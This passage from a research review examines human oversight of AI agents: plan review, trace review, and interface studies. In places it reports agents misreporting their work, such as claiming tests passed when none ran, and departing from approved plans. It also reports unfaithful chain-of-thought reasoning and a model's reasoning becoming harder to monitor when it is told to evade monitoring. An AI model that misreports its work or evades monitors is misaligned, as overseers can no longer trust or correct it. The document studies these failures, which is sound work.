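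The effort also depends on how the branches are arranged. In a block-structured diagram, every split has a matching join, much as every opening bracket in a formula has a closing one, so a reader can understand a block without looking outside it. Low-code LLM's format doesn't require this, because a jump can lead to any step. In an earlier study by Mendling of 2,000 diagrams, block structure was the best predictor of whether a diagram contained errors.

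That study compared different processes, and a diagram may be messy because the work itself is. Dumas, La Rosa and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Business Process Models*, avoided this problem by comparing unstructured and block-structured diagrams of the same processes. They used software to rearrange 59 unstructured diagrams from IBM's consulting work into blocks. The diagrams became less tangled but grew from an average of 25 boxes and gateways to 38, because some steps had to appear more than once. In one invoicing process, the step that sends the payment request appears once in the unstructured diagram and twice in the block-structured version.

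Dumas and colleagues gave 55 students eight processes, each either in its original form or restructured into blocks, and asked six questions about each. Overall, neither form led to better answers. There was a clear difference for four processes, of which students understood two better in blocks and two better in the original form. One of the two they understood better in blocks was the process that grew most when restructured, from 20 boxes and gateways to 33. Restructuring seemed to help mainly when it didn't add gateways, but there were exceptions, and eight processes are too few to establish a rule.

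These results suggest that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how hard a workflow is to review. A longer version may be easier to read if its structure is simpler. But the students only read the diagrams, whose steps had letters instead of names. Someone who edits a workflow also has to find every copy of a repeated step. For example, a manager who changes the wording of one refund email may forget to change the other.

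### Nesting

A common way to present a long workflow is to group its steps and show each group as a single step that the reader can open. Low-code LLM lets users do the reverse by extending one step into a smaller workflow. Experts disagree on how big a group should be. Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2015) found recommendations of five to seven elements, five to 15, and up to 50.

Nesting steps into groups reduces the effort of review only if few steps in different groups depend on each other. If the 24 refund steps form four groups of six, each group has 15 pairs of steps, and the four groups form six pairs with one another. That makes 66 pairs to consider instead of 276, but the six pairs of groups stand for all 216 pairs of steps in different groups.

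Suppose one group, called "Check the order", converts the price into the customer's currency, and another, called "Pay the refund", treats the price as if it were still in dollars. Both groups look right when the manager opens them, and so does the top level. The error is that two steps conflict, and the manager never sees them together. An error inside a single group is also easy to miss if the group has a reassuring name and the manager doesn't open it.

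Early experiments on nesting were small and gave mixed results. Turetken and colleagues describe one by Reijers and Mendling, in which 28 consultants answered questions about two real processes. Nesting made no significant difference for one process and helped with the other, which had more groups. In another experiment, nesting lowered the mental effort that nine people reported but didn't change how many questions they answered correctly. Studies of related diagrams found that understanding got worse with more levels of nesting.

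Turetken and colleagues' own experiment was much larger. They showed each process with every step visible, with every step visible and outlines around related steps, or with related steps collapsed into groups that people had to view separately.

| Version | Correct answers out of 9 | Rated ease of understanding (4 to 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Every step visible | 5.59 | 21.05 |
| Every step visible, with outlines | 5.48 | 20.16 |
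| Collapsed groups | 5.17 | 19.10 |

The overall differences in correct answers were small enough to be due to chance. But on questions about details inside a group, people who saw the collapsed version did significantly worse than people who saw either of the other versions. They also found the diagram harder to understand than people who saw every step without outlines did. Collapsing the steps didn't clearly help with questions about the top level, where it should have helped most. Turetken and colleagues recommend outlining groups rather than showing them separately when understanding is critical. Yet in an earlier study they cite, 15 experts in process modelling preferred to view groups separately, so people may not prefer the version they understand best.

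Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, studied what happens when a reader has to combine information from different places. They divided a logistics process with 41 tasks into six parts and let 46 participants view only one part at a time. The participants judged whether statements about pairs of tasks were true while a camera tracked their eyes.

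| | Both tasks in one part | Tasks in two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 74% |
| Average time | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Time to find both tasks | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time to work out the answer | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Rated difficulty (0 to 4) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Guessing would get half of these statements right, so people would score 74% if they knew the answer about half the time and guessed the rest. They spent most of the extra time working out how the two tasks were related after finding them, so a better search box would solve only part of the problem.

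Schreiber and colleagues didn't test an undivided version, so the division may not have caused the difference. A question about two distant tasks may be harder in any diagram. Turetken and colleagues did test an undivided version, and collapsing the steps made no significant difference for questions that needed both the top level and a group. But they asked only three such questions per process, and their groups were levels of a hierarchy, while Schreiber and colleagues' parts were side by side and linked by the state of objects such as a container.

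In both experiments, readers did well when everything they needed was in view. Nesting is therefore most useful when each group is nearly self-contained and the reviewer has a question about one group. A reviewer who has to approve the whole workflow must also ask questions that span groups, and the top level doesn't show which groups depend on each other's details.

### Workflows with several agents

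Some systems divide a workflow among several agents, which adds another kind of dependency. In the shop, one agent might check orders, another pay refunds and a third write to customers. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which an agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it lacks. If the agent that writes to customers isn't told that the lamp arrived broken, it may send a refusal to someone who has just received a refund. Each agent has done its part correctly, so a reviewer who checks the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong.

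The formula for pairs of steps also applies to agents. Three agents can exchange information in three pairs, and six agents in 15. If all information passes through one coordinating agent among the six, the reviewer has only five connections to check, but the coordinator may leave out something the next agent needs. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer has to follow the plan while keeping in mind the agent's goals, its current state and what it has already done. With several agents, the overseer may have to do this for each one. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how the load grows with the number of agents.

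### The missing measurements for AI-written workflows

No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of an AI-written plan or trace and counted the errors that reviewers found, so it is unknown how quickly review gets harder as these workflows grow. Experiments on process diagrams are an imperfect substitute because they test comprehension, and a question about two particular tasks tells the reader where to look. A reviewer doesn't know where the errors are or whether there are any, and so may do worse than the participants in these experiments. However, a plan in ordinary language may be easier to read than a diagram in a special notation.

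If review effort grows in proportion to the number of steps, reviewing one 24-step plan takes about as much work as reviewing three eight-step plans. If it grows in proportion to the number of pairs of steps, the 24-step plan takes more than three times as much work, because it has 276 pairs and the three shorter plans have 84 in total. A researcher could test which pattern holds by planting the same errors in short and long versions of one workflow, with some errors confined to a single step and others involving two distant steps.

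## Reviewing a plan before it runs

Reviewing a plan is appealing because the system hasn't done anything yet. If the shop manager notices that the refund workflow ignores broken goods, fixing it takes a few words. A week later, the manager may also have to apologize to customers. A plan is also much shorter than a trace, and one edit can change many later actions. A new return period, for example, applies to every customer the agent serves afterwards.

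*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for improving the reliability of agents that operate computers, includes plan previews among five practical means of oversight. Previews show the intended workflow before any consequential step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists plan review as a form of oversight. Developers seem to agree, since *The Work Behind Delegation* reports that they concentrate their supervision on the plan so that they have less to supervise later.

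*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that plans prevent problematic actions. It compared four ways of overseeing agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions to the same degree when they occurred.

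### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people edit an agent's plan, supervise its actions, or do both. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, who each completed six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks were simulated, so no real money changed hands.

The agent first wrote a plan with numbered main steps and more detailed substeps. It then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as a bank transfer. People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who supervised execution saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or choose another. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. One group edited the plan, one supervised execution, one did both, and one did neither.

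Three of the six initial plans were flawed:

- Currency exchange: the plan put buying euros and selling dollars in one main step, so the agent carried out only the purchase.
- Credit card payment: the plan had no step for looking up the full card number.
- TV repair: the last step, notifying the user, did not match any action the agent could take.

The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered all requirements and included all necessary details. They also checked whether each task produced a correct result.

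| Task | Plan score, unedited | Plan score, edited | Correct results: neither | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
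| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. The group that did both had the most correct results, but the overall differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Pilot participants had rated the first three tasks as riskier than the others. These were also the tasks with flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality.

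### Helpful and harmful edits

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. The solution was to split the second main step in two so that the agent would make both transactions. People who only supervised execution could see that the agent had bought euros but had not sold dollars, but they could not add the missing action, and none of them got a correct result. Some errors are therefore much easier to fix in the plan, or can be fixed only there. Yet only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, even though a tutorial had explained how the steps worked.

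Editing lowered the scores of all three correct plans and of the TV repair plan. In the alarm task, it also led to fewer correct results. He et al. do not report which edits lowered the scores, but participants used the editing buttons most often to delete steps (394 times, compared with 183 for adding and 126 for splitting). Deleting a step also deleted its substeps, so someone who removed a step that looked redundant could have removed a date or time that the agent needed. He et al. suggest another cause, that participants could not tell what action a step would turn into.

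The scoring explains part of the harm, because a plan that starts with the top score can only stay the same or get worse. But editing also did not improve the credit card and TV repair plans, which both had room to improve.

Whether editing is worthwhile also depends on how many plans are flawed. Suppose reviewers repair 30% of flawed plans and spoil 5% of sound ones. If 50 out of 100 plans are flawed, they repair 15 and spoil two or three. If only four are flawed, they repair about one and spoil about five. At these rates, editing repairs more plans than it spoils only when more than one plan in seven is flawed. If better models produce fewer flawed plans, editing could therefore do more harm than good, unless reviewers become more careful about what they change or the flaws they repair are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

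### Why plausible plans misled people

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted one with a lower score. Trust was calibrated in about 50% of cases in each of the four groups. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done about as well.

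The figures imply that about 87% of participants in the two groups that couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the correct ones. Tankelevitch and colleagues would call this poor resolution, because people were about as confident in bad plans as in good ones.

The researchers think the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. Another found planning very challenging and mostly kept the original plans because they "looked fine". Starting from a finished plan may also make reviewers more likely to accept it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

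A plan also gives few outward signs that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. This experiment concerned finished code, but the problem may be worse for plans, because a plan that hasn't run can't crash or produce an absurd result that prompts the reviewer to look again.

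He and colleagues' measure of trust is weak because it compares people's answers with the quality of the plan, not with the outcome. The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent got a correct result 78% of the time without help, even though the paper's appendix describes the missing step as necessary. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without help. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the trip plan would have been wrong both times by this measure, but usually right about the outcome. The results are therefore better evidence that people failed to recognise flaws in plans than that they misjudged the agent's chances of success.

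Editing was also more demanding. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, it affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising execution affected effort and how well people thought they had done. The researchers conclude that both kinds of involvement increased cognitive load. They had planned for the study to take 30 minutes, and paid people who both edited and supervised for an extra ten.

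People who edited plans were less confident in them, and people who supervised execution were less confident in the execution. The group that did neither was the most confident about both. The lower confidence did not help people work out which plans to doubt.

### Which findings depend on the old model

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind current models, so the success rates in the experiment are out of date. A current agent would probably make both currency transactions even if the plan listed them under one step. The plan also made sense in ordinary English, and was flawed only because the test system turned each main step into one action.

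The findings about reviewers depend less on which model wrote the plans. A newer model can write plans that are at least as fluent and well organised, so there is no obvious reason their flaws would be easier to see. But a reviewer who approves every plan makes fewer mistakes as plans improve, and an experiment in which half the plans are flawed exaggerates how often that reviewer would be wrong in practice.

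The participants were also working on other people's errands, using account numbers and travel dates that the researchers supplied. Unlike the user in Mozannar and colleagues' laptop charger example, they could not add personal knowledge, such as a preferred hotel or a bank account they no longer use. People may therefore be better at reviewing plans for their own tasks.

### Sound plans carried out wrongly

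A reviewer can approve a perfect plan and still get the wrong result. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with top-scoring plans, about a third, ended wrongly. In 49% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as an option or a date. In another 49%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong action in 3%.

The trip to Japan shows why reviewing the plan could not prevent some of these errors. The plan told the agent to show the possible itineraries and have the user select one. When the agent ran without supervision, it usually picked one that didn't fit the request, and then booked hotels to match. Nobody could have found this error in the plan, because the itineraries did not exist until the agent searched for them. People who supervised execution could catch it, but they raised the success rate only from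 6% to 23%.

Newer models produce far fewer invalid actions, so that part of the failure rate reflects models from 2025 or earlier. Wrong details are harder to rule out because the right details often depend on information the agent finds only during the run.

The advantage of a short plan is limited because it is short partly by leaving decisions to the agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of telling an agent to go from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent wrote code for exactly that route, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. A more detailed plan would have revealed the misunderstanding, but would also have taken longer to write and check. The developers said they often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed. But one participant in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted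 that people needed to see all that detail.

### Treating the plan as a faithful proxy

Some experienced developers review an agent's plan instead of its code. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews from July and August 2025, several developers assumed that the plan accurately reflected what the agent did. If the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good too, which replaced a long code review with a much easier check. One developer described looking at the plan and mentioning anything that seemed wrong, then said, "I don't care what it does in between."

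These developers put a lot of work into the plans they relied on. They drafted them with the agent, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They also divided large tasks into small parts they could test separately. One developer learned not to leave an agent entirely alone after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project, failed to retain it and made a different one elsewhere hours later. That developer now settles the requirements, the technical specification and the implementation plan before the agent writes any code, so that it can "blindly follow" a list of tasks.

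The habit makes sense if the agent follows the plan, but the developers would have trouble noticing when it doesn't, because they rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that they rarely watched partly because the tasks were small. A small task leaves an agent less room to depart from its plan, so the habit may be safer for these developers than for someone who approves a plan for a whole day's work. The interviews don't show how often the habit let errors through.

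### How closely agents follow a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely coding agents follow the plans they receive. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent used one of four models to fix real software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. The researchers also removed the plan, deleted phases, added phases, changed the order, and repeated the plan during the run.

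They scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out (*c*), the share that it carried out in the right order (*o*), and how far it kept to the planned types of work (*f*). The overall score is:

compliance = (*c* × *o* × *f*)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the relevant code, changes it and stops has completed two of the four phases in the right order, so *c* and *o* are both 0.5. It has done nothing outside the plan, so *f* is 1. Its compliance is therefore about 0.63.

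Compliance with the four-phase plan varied by model. Devstral-small usually carried out all the phases in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems, and the two DeepSeek models often left out phases or did them in the wrong order. Each model averaged between 14 and 86 distinct actions per run, so even an agent that followed the plan made many decisions that the plan didn't mention.

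Some of the changes resemble edits a reviewer might make. When Liu and colleagues moved the reproduction test to after the fix, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. A reviewer who made that edit would have had little control over the order, even after approving a plan that specified it. Deleting a phase had more effect. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the instruction to test its fix, because it tended to submit wrong fixes that testing would have caught.

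Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent can do worse with a bad plan than with no plan. This is consistent with the harmful deletions that participants in He and colleagues' study may have made, but one model accounts for much of the effect. When Liu's team removed the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 failed to use its tools properly in 349 of the 497 tasks, which suggests that the change disrupted the model for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality.

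Departing from a plan can also be sensible. In some cases, an agent following the standard plan wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to satisfy it, while the same agent fixed the bug when it had no plan. An agent that never deviates would get stuck when a website is down or a file is missing. The difficulty for reviewers is that any change, useful or harmful, means the agent is no longer doing what they approved.

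These experiments used a general plan in the agent's standing instructions, and no person had reviewed it. An agent might follow a specific, recently approved plan more closely. The models tested are also no longer among the best, so their compliance rates may not apply to current agents.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, probably because error messages and file contents otherwise buried the original instructions. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* also kept the plan visible throughout the run. One described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

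Reminders leave open what should happen when the plan has to change. Suppose the employee in the Magentic-UI example approves a plan to book a shuttle, and the agent finds that the shuttle is full. If the agent books a taxi instead, it is doing something the employee didn't approve. If it asks for approval of the new plan, the employee has to review it in the middle of the run, knowing less than the agent about what has happened so far. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent changed its plan, so the employee may have to judge the taxi booking without knowing whether the shuttle was full.

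## Reviewing the record of what an agent did

If the shuttle is full and the agent books a taxi without asking, the employee may learn of the change only from the trace. Unlike a plan, a trace can contain evidence of what happened, but the agent writes part of it.

### What a trace contains

Software automatically records the tool calls and screenshots in a trace, while the agent writes the reasons, the summaries and a final report. The automatic log is tedious to read, and the agent's text is easier but may be wrong.

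Traces are long because agents work in small steps. To book a shuttle, an agent might open the site, close a cookie notice, choose a date, scroll through the times and fill in a form, and the trace might include a reason and a screenshot for each action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, while the median final report made four claims. Only about one action in eleven matched a claim in the report. But the study matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most four actions. Many of the actions missing from the reports may also have been unimportant.

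When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled the log more closely than the plan. But the further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this doesn't prove that any particular report was false. It does suggest that a summary is an unreliable way to find out whether an agent changed course.

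Some reports are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database problem, but its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out only by restarting the server. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none.

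*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines failures that users described, about 10% of which involved an agent misreporting what it had done. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on recorded actions.

### Missed errors in Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces from Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

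Magentic-UI is a team of agents. As Mozannar and colleagues explain, a lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns each step to an agent that browses the web, writes and runs code, or handles files. It can also assign a step to the user, such as proving to a website that they are human. After each round of work, the Orchestrator checks whether the step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. The user sees the agents' actions as text on one side of the screen and the browser or its screenshots on the other.

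In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Failed attempts | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three added items, but the cart had only two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
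| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They count failures by the person and the agent together, so they don't show what share of the agent's errors people missed. The aquarium task gives a better idea of how often that happened. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. One participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

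Many participants focused on the final answer or opened the trace only when something looked wrong, but an estimated price can look as plausible as a real one.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a trace. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study. This time the agent had already finished, and participants had to decide whether its answer was correct. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand:

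- Flowchart: boxes and arrows showed the agent's main actions in order.
- Citation: a short text justified the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- Specification: a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

People could still open the full trace with any of the summaries.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
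|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but going by the percentages, it beat the flowchart on wrong answers by only six judgements out of 23. Each summary also came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People using the specification went back to the full trace more often, which may have helped them find errors and may also explain why they took longer.

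On average, participants liked Magentic-UI's full trace least, but those who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

### Faster review without more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted.

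Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, which is no longer among the best models.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much the individual results vary:

*g* = (new average − original average) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

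When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the original. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and the correction about 0.97, so the effect size *g* is −41.2 / 61.7 × 0.97, or −0.65. A negative value means the new interface was faster. The researchers consider 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Original | New | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
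|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, both about right answers that people had rejected with the original interface. The published averages imply that people identified the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24.

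The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 on average when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign that they should look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped people tell which of their accepted answers were wrong.

With only 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The interval for accuracy ranges from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the study doesn't show that the interface had no effect on accuracy. The interval for time includes zero, so the apparent saving could be due to chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the researchers made several such comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. Under common assumptions, a study in which everyone tries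 both interfaces would need roughly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

Small studies are better at revealing how people go wrong than how often they do. Watching 12 people is enough to discover that experienced users can overlook a guessed price, but not to estimate how common this is among users in general.

### Why people missed errors

Participants often assumed an answer was right because the process looked reasonable. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Clear, well-organised plans misled people in a similar way in He and colleagues' experiment. But an agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and then copy the wrong number. A flowchart may make reviewers more likely to miss this kind of mistake because it draws attention to the sequence of steps and away from how well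 the agent carried out each one.

Two other studies of explanations had similar results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of a model's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or another explanation it had written. Of the answers they accepted after seeing a reasoning trace, 42% were wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who trusted and agreed with a model more were less likely to detect errors in its reasoning. They were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps themselves.

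Agents also make assumptions that people don't notice. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family in the aquarium task lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, but that visitors to a children's museum in Seattle lived in the state. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's resident price required ticking a box, so the agent seems to have taken the easier path each time. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

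Finally, people's idea of a correct answer changed as they watched. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu or asked for a different format after seeing the result. One received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough. When participants noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will still need to review results as models improve, because even a perfect agent can't follow a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

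### Too much detail or too little

A trace that lists every action contains the evidence of many errors, but people find it overwhelming. A summary is easier to read but can leave out the action that went wrong. For example, "Found ticket prices and calculated the savings" is a fair summary of the aquarium task, but it omits the agent's guess.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues keep the detail but organise it around the task's requirements. Someone checking the aquarium calculation could start with the requirement to use the price for a five-year-old and go straight to the evidence for it. The list of assumptions also covers things the agent didn't do, such as looking for resident prices, which a list of actions can't show. Participants valued both parts, although some still found the amount of information overwhelming.

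The ticks can be wrong because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent incorrectly recorded in the trace that it had met a requirement, that requirement still received a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A real product would have to generate the requirements, assumptions and highlights automatically, which could add more errors. However, the study may have understated the benefits. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

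Yan and colleagues report better results for VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's recorded actions and how they depend on one another. In their controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors faster and more accurately with it than with conventional logs. VibeTrace may have done better because it relies less on the agent's account of its work. But these tasks may be easier than deciding whether a plausible answer contains an error at all.

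### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a complete record of an agent's actions doesn't show why it chose them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may settle on an answer first and construct reasons for it afterwards. The written reasoning may also fail to reflect the computation behind it, or carry hidden information in its exact wording.

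Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a cue that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

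Agents may disclose less about information they find through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They included a cue about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result such as retrieved emails. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

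All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical text came in a message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

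These were matters of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance, so the results may not apply to an agent booking a shuttle. The test also can't prove that the cue caused a particular answer, although the researchers counted only cases where the model took no firm position without it. Still, agents get much of their information through tools, so reviewers of agent traces often face the situation in which the models disclosed least.

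Newer models are not clearly easier to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones. They also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of tests for faithfulness.

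An unfaithful reason matters less when the reviewer can check the decision another way. If the agent's stated reason for booking the 7:30 shuttle is that it arrives before work starts, the employee can check the timetable, whatever actually led to the choice. A claim that one supplier is the best of 40 is harder to check, because the employee would have to compare the suppliers again.

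## How repeated review wears down attention and skill

An employee who books one shuttle can stop to check the timetable. Someone who works with AI agents all day may face hundreds of such checks, nearly all of which reveal no error. They may then miss an error for any of three reasons, which discussions of AI oversight often treat as one.

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval prompts as the number of prompts grows. Automation bias, which Article 14 mentions, leads people to favour a machine's suggestion over evidence against it. Skill loss erodes the knowledge and ability people need to recognise errors. Suppose an agent asks the shop manager to approve a $900 refund for a $90 lamp. A manager with approval fatigue clicks "Approve" without reading the amount. A manager with automation bias notices the amount but assumes the agent has a reason for it. A manager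 who has lost skill no longer knows what the shop's lamps cost.

| | Time scale | What a break would do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Minutes to hours | Probably restore some attention |
| Automation bias | A single decision | Little by itself |
| Skill loss | Months or years | Nothing without practice |

All three lead to the same click, so a log of approvals can't tell them apart.

### The ironies of automation

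Engineers met these problems in process plants and aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated process becomes harder because skills deteriorate without use. People also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it, and they develop it only by using it and seeing how well it worked. An operator who has spent years watching a process may therefore be inexperienced at running it when it fails. Yet a failing process requires unusual actions, so the operator then needs more skill than average.

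Operators also need to know what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that time. People who only watch a system lose track of its state and so respond poorly when they have to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An approval prompt in the middle of a long run can put an agent's user in the same position.

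Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge notes that operators are commonly made to log readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to check a system that the organisation chose because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Green later saw the same mismatch in government algorithms.

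Bainbridge argues from earlier research and industrial cases, and parts of the argument don't apply well to agents. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air to work out what went wrong, but most agents can wait. A user who has lost track of a run can read the trace before answering, if they are willing to take the time.

### The vigilance decrement

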